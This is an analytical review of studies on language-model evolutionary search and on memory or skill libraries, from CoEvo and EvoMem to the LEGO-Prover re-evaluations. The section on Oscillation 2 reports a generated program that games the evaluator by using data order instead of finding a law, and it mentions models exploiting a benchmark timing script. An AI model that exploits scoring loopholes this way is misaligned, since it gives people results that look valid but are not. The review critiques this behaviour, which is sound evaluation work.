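Guo and colleagues compared CoEvo with LLM-SR, which Shojaee and colleagues introduced in 2024. LLM-SR applies FunSearch's method to equations. The model writes an equation as a program, and an evaluator measures how well it fits the data. A model trained on physics textbooks could reproduce a famous equation without discovering anything, so LLM-SR's test problems use altered equations that the model should not be able to reproduce from memory. Two of the four problems concern the acceleration of an oscillating object, one the growth of *E.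 coli* bacteria, and one how a material deforms under stress. The alterations don't rule out static reuse, because a model can still assemble an unfamiliar equation from familiar terms.

Both systems had 2,000 iterations per problem, which CoEvo divided into 100 generations of 20 samples. The table shows the normalised mean squared error, which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values. Always guessing the average would score 1, and a perfect equation would score 0. The test data lie outside the range of the training data.

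| Problem | Data | LLM-SR, gpt-3.5-turbo | CoEvo, gpt-3.5-turbo | LLM-SR, gpt-4o-mini | CoEvo, gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation 1 | Training | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Oscillation 1 | Test | 0.0004 | 0.00009 | 0.0003 | 0.00008 |
| Oscillation 2 | Training | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Oscillation 2 | Test | 0.0030 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00003 | 0.0002 |
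| *E. coli* growth | Training | 0.0207 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0214 | 0.0019 |
| *E. coli* growth | Test | 0.0547 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0264 | 0.0107 |
| Stress-strain | Training | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| Stress-strain | Test | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

Guo and colleagues write that CoEvo "consistently outperforms all other methods", but the results in their table are less consistent. With gpt-3.5-turbo, CoEvo has the smaller error in seven of the eight comparisons. With gpt-4o-mini, LLM-SR does better in three of the eight: both errors on Oscillation 2 and the training error on Oscillation 1. They also say that CoEvo depends very little on the choice of model, but its training error on *E. coli* growth is about a million times smaller with the older gpt-3.5-turbo than with gpt-4o-mini. They do not explain this difference.

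The CoEvo table gives a single figure for each case, without showing how much results vary between runs, which may be a great deal. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, ran their own search system ten times with the same set-up on an oscillator problem from LLM-SR's set. The final errors ranged from about 10⁻⁸·² to 10⁻⁴·⁷, a factor of roughly 3,000. Some of the gaps in the CoEvo table are much smaller than that, so they may be due to chance.

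The models are also very old by the standards of late 2026. Training data for gpt-3.5-turbo end in September 2021, and for gpt-4o-mini in October 2023. A current model might make better use of notes, or might already know most of what they contain. Yan and colleagues reran LLM-SR with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their result does not update the comparison. LLM-SR's best error in their ten runs was about 10⁻⁴·⁸, much larger than the training errors Guo and colleagues report for it with weaker models, presumably because the two teams set up or scored the problem differently.

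### Fresh solutions with and without the library

The comparison with LLM-SR cannot isolate the effect of the library, because CoEvo also has the idea tree, several forms of solution and its own evolutionary operators. Guo and colleagues therefore tested the stored ideas separately. They took the ideas CoEvo had collected on Oscillation 1 and *E. coli* growth and had the models write 50 new solutions for each problem, with and without those ideas in the prompt. The solutions with stored ideas had lower average errors and varied less, and the best of them reached low errors sooner.

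This is evidence of reuse, though the benefit depended on the problem. As the library developed over 2,000 iterations, the errors of newly written solutions fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on Oscillation 1 and *E. coli* growth, but hardly changed on the stress-strain problem. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the stress-strain problem being a simple equation whose constants must be fitted to measurements, so a note about the equation's form adds little.

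But the ideas came from earlier work on the same problem, and some may have come close to stating the answer. Guo and colleagues did not include a control in which the prompt contained 30 ideas about oscillators that the model had written before any search. If those ideas helped just as much, the benefit would come from knowledge the model already had, and writing it down would only have made it easier to use.

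The CoEvo paper also reports no full run without the library. Such a run would still have had an archive of good solutions, from which the model might have worked out the same ideas. The test of 50 solutions shows that the notes help a model that starts afresh, but not that keeping notes leads a 2,000-iteration search to a better final equation.

### The shortcut in Oscillation 2

The Oscillation 2 task was to find a formula that gives an object's acceleration from quantities such as its position and velocity. CoEvo's smallest error came from a candidate, found with gpt-3.5-turbo, that applies numpy.gradient, a standard function for estimating slopes, to the list of velocities. This method works because the evaluator processes the data strictly in time order, but the candidate contains no law of motion.

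Suppose the velocity is 2.00 metres per second at the start, 1.90 after 0.1 seconds and 1.78 after 0.2 seconds. The function estimates the acceleration at the middle moment from the values on either side:

(1.78 − 2.00) / 0.2 = −1.1 metres per second squared.

This is very accurate if the measurements are close together, but it would be equally accurate for a pendulum, a car or a falling stone, so it gives no information about the forces on this particular object. It also can't predict the motion, because the estimate for any moment requires the velocity just after that moment.

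Guo and colleagues present the result as a success, an example of CoEvo's ability to find unconventional solutions that suit the evaluation process. This view has some merit. An engineer who has a log of velocities and wants accelerations would do what the candidate does, and would not need the law of motion. Nobody told the model to try this method, and neither LLM-SR nor CoEvo with gpt-4o-mini found it.

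The other reading is that this is evaluator exploitation, since the candidate's score depends on the order of the data. For a benchmark of equation discovery, this reading is more convincing. Guo and colleagues say that a method should reach a near-zero error here by recovering the underlying expression for acceleration. Shuffling the measurements would separate the two kinds of solution. A true law would give the same answers as before, because it uses only the state of the object at each moment, while the slope estimates would become meaningless. The test data evidently did not provide such a check, since the candidate's error was as small there as on the training data.

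The shortcut also affected the written memory. After the discovery, the library grew to cover a wider range of ideas, because any idea that involved numpy.gradient helped the score, but new solutions written with the library had far larger errors than the best candidate. Guo and colleagues suggest adding a step that condenses the library to its useful ideas. That would shorten the notes but would not remove the shortcut, which raises the score more than any other idea. A library that stores whatever raises the score will store loopholes as well as real laws, and the model will then see those loopholes again when it uses the library.

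Loopholes in scoring have to be closed in the evaluator. Before testing PACEvolve on writing fast code for graphics processors, Yan and colleagues modified the benchmark's timing script to close known loopholes, including some that language models had exploited.

### How a search's own history can mislead it

Notes can also do harm when they are all accurate. Yan and colleagues first tried the oscillator problem with a plain system that adds a summary of each attempt and its result to the prompt. Runs that did not find a good equation early were unlikely to find one later. They suspect that the growing history was responsible. Most attempts fail, so the prompt fills up with failures, and the model keeps proposing variations on them instead of trying something different. They call this context pollution.

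They describe this as a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that a run that starts badly has poor candidates to build on, so it might stall even without notes.

PACEvolve is designed to limit the damage. It separates broad ideas, such as adding momentum to an optimiser, from specific experiments, such as trying a particular momentum value. When an idea has too many experiments, the model condenses them into a short summary, and when there are too many ideas, it discards the least promising. A separate log of everything tried is meant to stop the model from accidentally returning to a discarded idea.

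The second measure is to go back. Let sₜ be the best error after generation t and r the target, here zero. The system measures relative progress as

Rₜ = (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ) / (sₜ₋₁ − r).

Improvements from 0.10 to 0.05 and from 0.0010 to 0.0005 both give 0.5, so the measure treats early and late progress alike. When a running average of Rₜ falls too low, the system returns to an earlier state, usually from near the start, and deletes the history since then.

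Yan and colleagues added these parts one at a time and ran each version ten times, for 1,000 iterations per run. Managing the notes improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs remained stuck. They point out that pruning never removes the best idea so far, even if that idea is holding the search back. Backtracking freed the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse. Letting parallel searches exchange results when they stalled improved the average again.

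A search can improve after deleting its recent history, which is fairly good evidence that the history was doing harm. This does not show that the written summaries caused the harm, because backtracking restores an earlier state of the whole search. The evidence from the note-management step is also ambiguous, because that step makes the model propose several ideas and choose among them before it writes any code.

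A history can also mislead by suggesting the wrong cause. Suppose a search for circle packings has produced 40 programs. Half of them start from a hexagonal layout, and half use a good optimiser. The optimiser raises the score from 2.50 to 2.61, and the layout makes no difference. But both first appeared at about the same time, so 18 of the 20 hexagonal programs have the optimiser, while only 2 of the other 20 do. The hexagonal programs then average about 2.60 and the others about 2.51. A model that reads this record could easily write a note that wrongly recommends hexagonal layouts, even though the averages are correct.

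*CausalEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to detect such errors. A language model lists features of the programs that might explain their scores, and the system estimates the effect of each. It then looks for surprises, such as a feature that usually goes with high scores but lowers the score in a new combination. In the packing example, a hexagonal program without the optimiser would score 2.50 and count as a surprise. The model must propose an explanation, perhaps a hidden factor such as the optimiser, which later candidates can test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated effects may be biased, because the samples are small and some factors may be unlisted. They rely more on the ranking of the estimates than on their size.

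The experiments in CausalEvolve provide only weak support. The paper reports better averages than ShinkaEvolve on all four tasks tested, with three runs each. But its own figures for packing 26 circles show a slightly lower final average for CausalEvolve, 2.476 against 2.479. Both are below the 2.541 that a plain grid with one extra circle achieves. On a mathematics competition, where the candidates were programs that direct a language model, CausalEvolve scored 38.9% and ShinkaEvolve 34.4%, a difference of about one question. A version of CausalEvolve without the part that chooses which measured properties of the results to pursue did as well there as the full system.

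Chen and colleagues also say that existing systems oscillate as they approach the best known results. They report no measurements of this, and averages below a plain grid's score are far from the best known packing.

### What shared ideas could save

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), a later paper by the same group, describes more precisely what a search can learn from its history. It defines an idea as a property that programs can share, such as "refines the layout with linear programming". An idea is either present or absent in a program, or takes one of a few values. The set of ideas is faithful if a program's score depends only on its ideas, not on other details of the code.

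They prove a theorem about how much a search can save if programs share structure. There are K possible programs, and the search wants one whose score is close to the best. Suppose each program p has d known features φ₁(p), …, φ_d(p), and its true score is a weighted sum of them,

F(p) = w₁φ₁(p) + … + w_dφ_d(p),

with unknown weights. Suppose also that for every feature there is a program that has that feature alone. The search can test each of these d programs several times, estimate the weights, and predict the scores of all the others without running them. The number of evaluations it needs grows in proportion to d log K. The logarithm appears because the predictions must be accurate for all K programs at once. If the programs have nothing in common, a score reveals nothing about any other program, and the number grows in proportion to K.

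With a million programs (K) and 20 features (d), and ignoring constants, d log K is 20 × 13.8, or about 276, compared with 1,000,000 for K. Including the constants reduces the advantage of shared structure. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation equal to the acceptable shortfall, and the search should succeed 95% of the time, the formulas give about 2,800 evaluations with shared structure and at least 288,000 without it. If the evaluator has no random error, as in most mathematical problems, the numbers are 20 and 1,000,000 evaluations.

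The theorem assumes that the features are already known, although finding them is the hard part, and that their effects add up. If the effect of each idea depends on all the others, the search has to learn a separate value for every combination. Twenty yes-or-no ideas have 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, combinations, so the saving over a million programs would disappear. The alternative, in which programs are completely unrelated, is also unrealistic because language models learn in training that similar programs tend to have similar scores. The theorem therefore shows how valuable a good set of ideas could be, but not how much an actual search gains by writing ideas down.

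Another theorem in the paper explains why a search can fail to learn which of its ideas matter. Suppose every packing program a search has tested uses both a hexagonal start and linear programming. The scores would be the same whichever of the two was responsible for them, so the record can't be used to determine which it was. Suppose also that each case has a different best program, and that any other program would be worse by at least Δ. Because the record is the same in both cases, the search would recommend each program with the same probability in both, and at most one of the two best programs can have a probability above one half. In at least one case, then, the expected loss is at least Δ/2, however many such programs the search tests.

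This situation is common because a successful search mostly tests variations of its best programs, so the ideas those programs share stop varying. The search can get out of this situation by testing programs that have one idea without the other, even if those programs look unpromising.

More testing doesn't help if the evaluator cannot distinguish the cases. Both papers include an example. In Chen and colleagues' paper, a checker for circle packings allows overlaps of up to a millionth, and an exact checker might rank the programs differently. In Oscillation 2, the slope estimate is a shortcut that is ideal for processing more velocity logs, but predicting the motion requires the law. The scores cannot show which of these the user wants to do.

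### ExpEvolve's results

ExpEvolve is an attempt to put these theorems into practice. The system regularly looks for pairs of programs whose scores differ widely in a way its current ideas don't predict. A language model reads the pairs and proposes ideas that might explain the difference, and a separate call to the model labels every program in the archive by which of these ideas it has. An idea enters the memory if at least five programs have it, at least five lack it, and the two groups' average scores clearly differ.

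Chen and colleagues stress that such a difference is only an association. The system therefore tests each idea by asking the model for new programs that add or remove it, then comparing their scores with those of programs from the same generation written without that instruction. When progress stops, the system tells the model to avoid the ideas that the best programs share, in line with the theorem about ideas that never vary.

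The main experiment covered 11 mathematical problems, with 200 programs per run and three runs per setting. Chen and colleagues divided the 200 programs into either 20 generations of 10 or 10 generations of 20. They mainly compared ExpEvolve with the simple baseline they built it on, which shows the model three randomly chosen earlier programs. The table gives average final scores for six of the problems. The first problem is to fill a 29 × 29 grid with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible. The kissing number is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions. Higher scores are better except for minimum overlap.

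| Problem | ExpEvolve, 20 × 10 | Baseline, 20 × 10 | ExpEvolve, 10 × 20 | Baseline, 10 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard matrix | 0.921 | 0.664 | 0.926 | 0.835 |
| 26 circles | 2.635 | 2.617 | 2.635 | 2.623 |
| 26 circles, radii set by linear programming | 2.635 | 2.635 | 2.635 | 2.552 |
| Kissing number | 526 | 413 | 582 | 582 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8825 | 0.8398 | 0.8825 | 0.8825 |
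| Minimum overlap | 0.3810 | 0.3816 | 0.3810 | 0.3810 |

Across all 11 problems and both settings, ExpEvolve has the better average in 18 of 22 comparisons and ties in the other four, counting minimum-overlap scores as equal if they agree to four decimal places. Some of the 18 gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but if the additions did nothing, the baseline would probably have won some comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran the main experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found similar advantages with other recent models, including Gemini-3.7-Flash, so this evidence is much more up to date than CoEvo's.

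The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. On four problems, ExpEvolve reached the baseline's final average with 1.7 to 26.2 times fewer programs. The three largest ratios, 26.2, 18.6 and 11.1, come from cases where it needed only 5, 10 and 13 programs. Stored ideas can't have produced these early leads, because the idea memory starts empty and the system does not look for ideas until the archive holds 15 working programs. With only three runs, chance is a likely explanation, though the early prompts may also have differed in other ways. The remaining ratios range from 1.7 to 6.3.

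The most direct evidence about ordinary notes comes from Chen and colleagues, who added a written summary to the baseline and tested it on four problems. The summary included up to five recommendations, and a model rewrote it after every generation. It helped early in the search, but then improvement slowed, while ExpEvolve kept improving. They think this happened because a summary gives the model extra context but does not control which ideas the search tests. The result is consistent with the finding in PACEvolve that notes can hinder a search, but it comes from only four problems. One of them, the kissing number, provides little evidence about the end of a search, because the baseline without notes finished level with ExpEvolve in the setting they used.

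Chen and colleagues also examined whether the stored ideas were related to the improvements. The ideas correctly predicted which of two archived programs had the higher score in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the problem. This is partly because the system had selected ideas that separated high scores from low ones in the same archive. In one run examined in detail, 6 of the 11 new best programs came from prompts to add or remove an idea. Those prompts produced 92 of the 200 programs, so they would have produced about 5 of the 11 if they were no better than the other prompts.

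Chen and colleagues added ExpEvolve to OpenRSI, an existing system for improving machine-learning code, and let the versions with and without it continue from the same 20 earlier attempts. After 50 more evaluations, the version with ExpEvolve had the better average on all six machine-learning tasks. An early lead cannot explain this difference, since both versions had the same starting point. But the improvement may not come from ExpEvolve's notes, because ExpEvolve also changes how the system chooses edits and responds to plateaus, and Chen and colleagues report no run that removes only the notes.

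## Experiments on carrying knowledge from one search to the next

A note can help within one search because it almost states the answer. For example, the note "friction grows with the cube of speed" helps a model that is still working on the same oscillator, but not one that is packing circles. Transfer to another problem is therefore a stricter test than improvement within a run, because the stored knowledge has to be general enough to apply elsewhere and the system has to recognise where it applies.

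A system with a memory may do better on the second problem for reasons other than transfer. Such systems usually make extra calls to the language model, and sensible advice in a prompt may help whether or not an earlier search produced it. Most experiments also stop after the system has filled its memory once and worked on new problems, so they cannot detect whether gains compound over a longer series of searches.

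### How EvoMem stores and retrieves ideas

*EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to GigaEvo, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. During a search, the model records a short description of each change it makes to a program, often with a reason. EvoMem processes these records in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** When the search is over, the system discards invalid programs and the ones it started from. A language model then sorts the recorded changes into new ideas, revisions of known ideas, and rewordings. One search yields about 100 ideas on average.
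2. **Filtering.** The system compares the program that introduced an idea with its best parent, with other programs made from the same parent, and with its own descendants. It favours ideas that raised the score and rarely led to worse descendants. About 13 ideas per search enter the memory.
3. **Storage.** Each idea gets a card, which also records the task, the explanation of why the idea helped, and the programs it came from. If an existing card describes the same mechanism, the model can merge the two.
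4. **Retrieval.** Before each mutation in a later search, a language model picks the earlier tasks that seem relevant. The system searches the cards from those tasks and adds at most three ideas to the prompt, which the model is free to ignore.

For each test problem, Volkov and colleagues removed every card that came from the same problem. They kept cards from closely related problems, so a search on the kissing number in 12 dimensions could use ideas from 11 dimensions. Some ideas came from less similar problems. One packing program had placed its circles on a fixed grid, and the model changed it so that the circles pushed one another apart. That idea came from the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

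### EvoMem's gains

Volkov and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to run GigaEvo with and without the memory, and compared matched pairs of runs. They calculated the speed-up by dividing the number of candidates the run without memory needed to reach its best score by the number the run with memory needed to reach that same score. Besides geometry, the tests covered multi-step question answering (HotpotQA and HoVer), numerical programs (AlgoTune) and code for graphics processors (KernelBench).

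| Problem | Average gain in score | Lowest speed-up | Average speed-up | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 circles | 5.21% | 3.29 | 9.26 | 22.00 |
| 26 circles | 5.88% | 0.31 | 5.06 | 9.00 |
| Heilbronn | 3.86% | 0.31 | 6.01 | 16.17 |
| Kissing number, 12 dimensions | 0.00% | 6.17 | 6.78 | 7.40 |
| Hexagon packing | 3.69% | 0.75 | 5.75 | 12.50 |
| HoVer | 2.42% | 1.92 | 2.71 | 3.50 |
| AlgoTune | 7.90% | 0.82 | 8.58 | 16.33 |
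| KernelBench | 16.89% | 0.05 | 3.44 | 9.00 |
| HotpotQA | 11.79% | 1.27 | 5.75 | 12.00 |

Across the nine rows, the average gain is 6.4% and the average speed-up is 5.9. No run with memory finished with a lower score than the paired run without memory, which would be unlikely if memory had no effect.

The average speed-up is less informative. In the worst case, 0.05, the run with memory needed 20 times as many candidates. An ordinary average of ratios understates such failures, because a slow run's ratio can be at most 1 below parity, while a fast run's can be 10 or 20 above it. AlgoTune's average of 8.58 is midway between its extremes, 0.82 and 16.33, as it would be if there were only two pairs of runs. In that case the geometric mean, in which "twice as fast" and "half as fast" cancel out, would be about 3.7. The averages for HoVer and the kissing number are also midway between their extremes.

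The runs without memory were sometimes weak. On 26 circles they averaged 2.422, below the plain grid's 2.541. The runs with memory averaged 2.558, still well short of AlphaEvolve's 2.635, so in this case memory mostly improved a poor search to a mediocre one. On 32 circles the average rose from 2.787 without memory to 2.929 with it, close to the best known value of 2.937.

### Why the model adopts so few ideas

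Volkov and colleagues also checked whether the model followed the advice. An automated audit compared each new program with its parents and counted an idea as adopted if the new program introduced or clearly strengthened it. The model adopted 4.05% of the retrieved ideas, compared with 0.25% of ideas drawn at random from the same memory. It adopted at least one retrieved idea in only 136 of 1,442 programs (9.4%).

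Such a low rate does not rule out a real effect. Most runs lasted about 30 generations of eight programs each, so a run would contain roughly 23 programs that adopted something. Later programs inherit a successful change from their parents without adopting it again, so one good early change could account for most of a run's improvement.

Retrieved ideas may also help when programs don't adopt them. Among mutations with retrieved ideas in the prompt, 47.9% gave valid programs, compared with 40.2% of the others in the same runs. So few programs adopted an idea that adoption can't easily explain the difference. The retrieved text might have led the model to write more careful code, or the system might have retrieved ideas more often when the parent program was already sound.

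The comparison with random ideas shows that the retrieval step finds relevant advice, but not how often the model would have produced the same ideas without it. Most randomly chosen ideas have little to do with the task, so their low adoption rate is unsurprising. A better baseline would be how often programs written without any memory introduce the ideas that EvoMem would have retrieved. Many of those ideas are textbook techniques that the model had already learned in training, such as simulated annealing or storing the results of repeated calculations.

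An experiment on 32 circles, with five new runs per condition, comes closest to distinguishing between these explanations. The last column shows how far each condition moved from the average score without memory toward the best known score, as a share of the distance between them.

| Condition | Average score | Standard deviation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.8151 | 0.0683 | 0% |
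| Random ideas from memory | 2.8219 | 0.0681 | 5.6% |
| Retrieval without full re-ranking | 2.8379 | 0.2210 | 18.7% |
| No selection of relevant tasks | 2.8714 | 0.1148 | 46.2% |
| Generic advice | 2.8805 | 0.0530 | 53.7% |
| Full EvoMem | 2.9338 | 0.0044 | 97.4% |

Generic advice, which required no earlier search, closed more than half of the gap. At face value, about half of EvoMem's gain on this problem needs no accumulated knowledge. Random ideas barely helped, so adding text to the prompt is not enough by itself.

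The remaining advantage over generic advice is the best evidence that the stored ideas mattered, but it is not conclusive. The difference of 0.053 is about 2.2 standard errors, and a conventional significance test with five runs per condition would require about 2.8. The difference between full EvoMem and no memory is clearer, at 3.9 standard errors. EvoMem's runs were also far more consistent, and its worst run beat the best run without memory.

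Like CoEvo's test of stored ideas, the experiment lacks a condition in which the model writes its own advice about the problem before any search. It therefore can't show whether the earlier searches contributed anything the model lacked, even just knowledge of which familiar techniques work.

### SEDIMA's warm and cold starts

*SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) uses a similar memory with three levels. The lowest level holds raw records of each evaluation. For the middle level, a language model turns each record into a short insight about why a change helped or hurt, so SEDIMA also learns from failures. The top level groups similar insights. Before a mutation, the system retrieves up to nine insights, and the model condenses them into three recommendations.

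They added this memory to OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve and tested five models on AlgoTune and on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems with no known perfect solution. The memory came from problems outside the test set, and each search evaluated 100 candidates. Scores rose by 5.5% on AlgoTune and 6.6% on ALE-Bench, and all 20 combinations of model, search system and benchmark improved. They ran each combination only once with memory and once without, but if the memory made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all 20 scores would move in the same direction only about once in 500,000 attempts.

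On AlgoTune under OpenEvolve, searches with memory needed 32% fewer steps to match the best score of searches without it, but they did not need less computing. A step with memory takes about three model calls, because the model also has to write the insight and the recommendations, so a search that saves a third of its steps would still make about twice as many calls. The extra calls probably don't explain the better scores, though. When Abaskohi and colleagues retrieved insights at random, ALE-Bench scores under OpenEvolve rose only from 1,094 to 1,103, compared with 1,174 when they retrieved relevant ones.

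Another of their experiments varied the origin of the memory.

| Memory at the start | AlgoTune speed-up of programs | ALE-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.67 | 1,113.7 |
| From other problems in the same benchmark | 1.75 | 1,187.8 |
| From the other benchmark | 1.70 | 1,146.5 |

Memory from the other benchmark helped less than half as much as memory from the same one, which is consistent with some lessons being general and others specific to a type of problem.

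In the first row, the system was supposed to start with an empty memory and fill it during the run, so the comparison would isolate the value of earlier runs. But the row's ALE-Bench score, 1,113.7, is exactly the average of the ten main runs that had no memory. Either writing notes during the run added nothing, or the row's figures come from runs without memory. If they do, the table can't separate the effect of experience with earlier problems from the effect of notes written during the current one.

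EvoMem and SEDIMA each test a single transfer of memory from earlier searches to later ones. The memory may combine lessons from many earlier searches, but neither paper reports a series in which each search adds to the memory and the next one starts with the updated version.

### Libraries that were hardly ever reused

Papers on earlier systems made similar claims, some of which were not supported when examined more closely. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas (small proved statements) as it writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle. TroVE stores Python functions as it solves mathematics problems. Both papers reported higher accuracy than simpler methods and attributed the improvement to the growing library.

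Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often LEGO-Prover and TroVE reused what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE ended with 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused a stored function in a correct solution three times, and the reused functions only tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square.

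They then tested both systems without reuse. In a small test on 12 problems, a version of LEGO-Prover that shared nothing between problems solved one fewer than the original. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four areas of mathematics they tested.

A lemma that never reappears word for word could still be useful as a model for a new one. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) measured how much of each lemma appeared in later proofs, allowing for edits. Lemmas that the system had put in the prompt did influence individual proofs, but they were no more likely than other lemmas to appear in proofs of two different problems, so the system was not reusing them across problems.

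LEGO-Prover's higher accuracy came from extra computing. With GPT-4o, on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and a simpler method without a library solved 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and with equal budgets the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the simpler method solved twice as many problems as LEGO-Prover on the same budget.

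Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found the same for TroVE. In the published comparison, the simple method scored 12% and TroVE 20%. The simple method reached 24% when it was allowed 15 attempts per problem, as TroVE was. TroVE reached 25% after the researchers corrected an error in how it chose its final answer, but the one-point difference was not significant.

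These results come from older models, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that the benchmarks may contain little worth reusing, since the problems are varied and standard Python libraries already cover what they have in common. EvoMem also shows more reuse on new problems than these systems do. It never retrieves a card from the problem it is working on, so every idea it adopts came from a different problem. But a loosely worded idea is much easier to match than an exact lemma, and EvoMem's comparisons, like LEGO-Prover's original ones, are based on the number of attempts rather than cost.

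More recent experiments show that the contents of a library can matter. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) split libraries of skills, which are stored procedures for an agent to follow, in half by how useful the skills looked for the test tasks. It reports that agents did better with the more promising half in all six comparisons, although they retrieved the same number of skills from each half.

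In robotics, *SEAR* (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, libraries of text and code written by different models. The model completed 46.9% of the tasks with no library, 42.4% with its own, 55.7% with one by Kimi K3 and 60.6% with one by Claude Opus. Only the library changed, so its contents must have caused the differences. However, some of the gain from Opus's library may be knowledge that Opus already had from training, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not accumulate anything useful in its own library, since it did worse with that library than with none.

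### Longer chains of tasks

The longest chains of tasks come from outside evolutionary search, in experiments on agents that do office, coding or research work. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields so that later tasks called for skills from earlier ones. After each task the agent received feedback and could write or revise skills. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, this agent scored higher than one that started every task afresh.

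They then tested whether the skills were responsible. In three of the fields, two models went through the same sequence of tasks with the same feedback but could not write skills, so they had only the record of earlier tasks. Agents that started fresh averaged 0.469, those with only the record 0.585, and those that also kept a skill library 0.582. Keeping a skill library did not raise the average score, though it helped on tasks with exact answers and hurt on open-ended ones. GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, built larger libraries than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less.

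Experience clearly helped. With the plain record, GPT-5.3-Codex raised its share of exactly correct answers in healthcare from 32% to 86%, though part of that gain could have come from learning what form of answer the evaluator expects.

*From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for skills. Its system, MSCE, turns a procedure into a skill only if records from several tasks support it, and lowers the skill's rating when it fails. Performance rose with each increase in earlier experience. Between no experience and the full amount, the success rate rose by 17 percentage points in mathematics, 15 in software engineering and 14 in information retrieval. Judging by the published percentages, the software test had only 26 tasks, so the 15-point gain there means four more tasks solved.

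Tang and colleagues also tested transfer between fields. In all six pairings, an agent that had first worked in another field did better than one that had not, by 3.9 points on average. Because it also had more experience in total, the result shows that experience from another field is better than none, but not how it compares with more practice in the same field.

Success can rise with experience whether skills compound, with earlier ones helping the agent find later ones, or simply add up. Suppose each batch of 25 tasks yields one skill that solves another 4% of the test, and no skill helps the agent find another. Success would still rise steadily, by 16 points over 100 tasks. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues removed early skills to see whether the agent then found fewer or worse ones later. The evidence for accumulation through written memory is therefore much stronger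 than the evidence for compounding.

### When a growing memory does harm

Long chains also reveal a problem that may not show up in a single handover. Many systems ask a language model to rewrite the memory after every task to keep it short. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, followed such memories through many updates. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 64% with a memory distilled from 8 earlier episodes, but fell to 20% after 128 episodes, the same as with no memory.

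The most striking test used 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The model went through the puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and updated its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only 53% of them when using the notes. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

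Stronger agents with full control over their own memories had the same trouble. The table shows their accuracy on a stream of such puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best point is inevitable, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. It is fairer to compare the final results with those obtained without memory. Two models ended below that baseline, one fell back to it, and only Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain.

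Zhang and colleagues identify several causes. The model merges lessons from puzzles that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, and bases new notes on earlier mistakes. In a search for ways to pack circles, for example, "let the circles near the corners differ in size" could become "let circles differ in size", which is bad advice for a problem that requires equal circles.

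To find out which part of the process caused the problem, they restricted what each update could do. GPT-5.4 reached 43% accuracy when it could rewrite its notes freely, 50% when it could only add notes, and 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. It reached 70% when it could only add notes and could not see the old ones while writing. With the raw records of earlier puzzles and no notes, it reached 77%.

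A library's size can also do harm. In an experiment discussed in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), enlarging small sets of skills known to help to 202 skills lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points. The experimenters had selected cases in which the original skills worked well, so the typical loss may be smaller. According to *Skill-Use* (2026), agents with larger libraries seldom pick the wrong skill and more often fail to use any. This may also partly explain why programs in EvoMem ignore most of the advice.

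A memory that helps on average can still hurt performance on individual tasks. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), skill cards helped a simulated household robot succeed in 58 of 300 attempts that would otherwise have failed, but caused 32 failures in attempts that would have succeeded. In Tang and colleagues' study, a version that stored all its experience in one unsorted pool did worse than an agent without memory in three of five fields.

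One safeguard against false lessons is to record how well each lesson has worked. *LegoSR* (2026) describes a system for discovering equations that keeps such a record across problems. A lesson in its library might state that, on very noisy data of a certain kind, one method with particular settings recovered the correct form of the equation in 65% of earlier runs. A false lesson's success rate would then drop as failures were recorded, which can't happen in a library that stores only advice.

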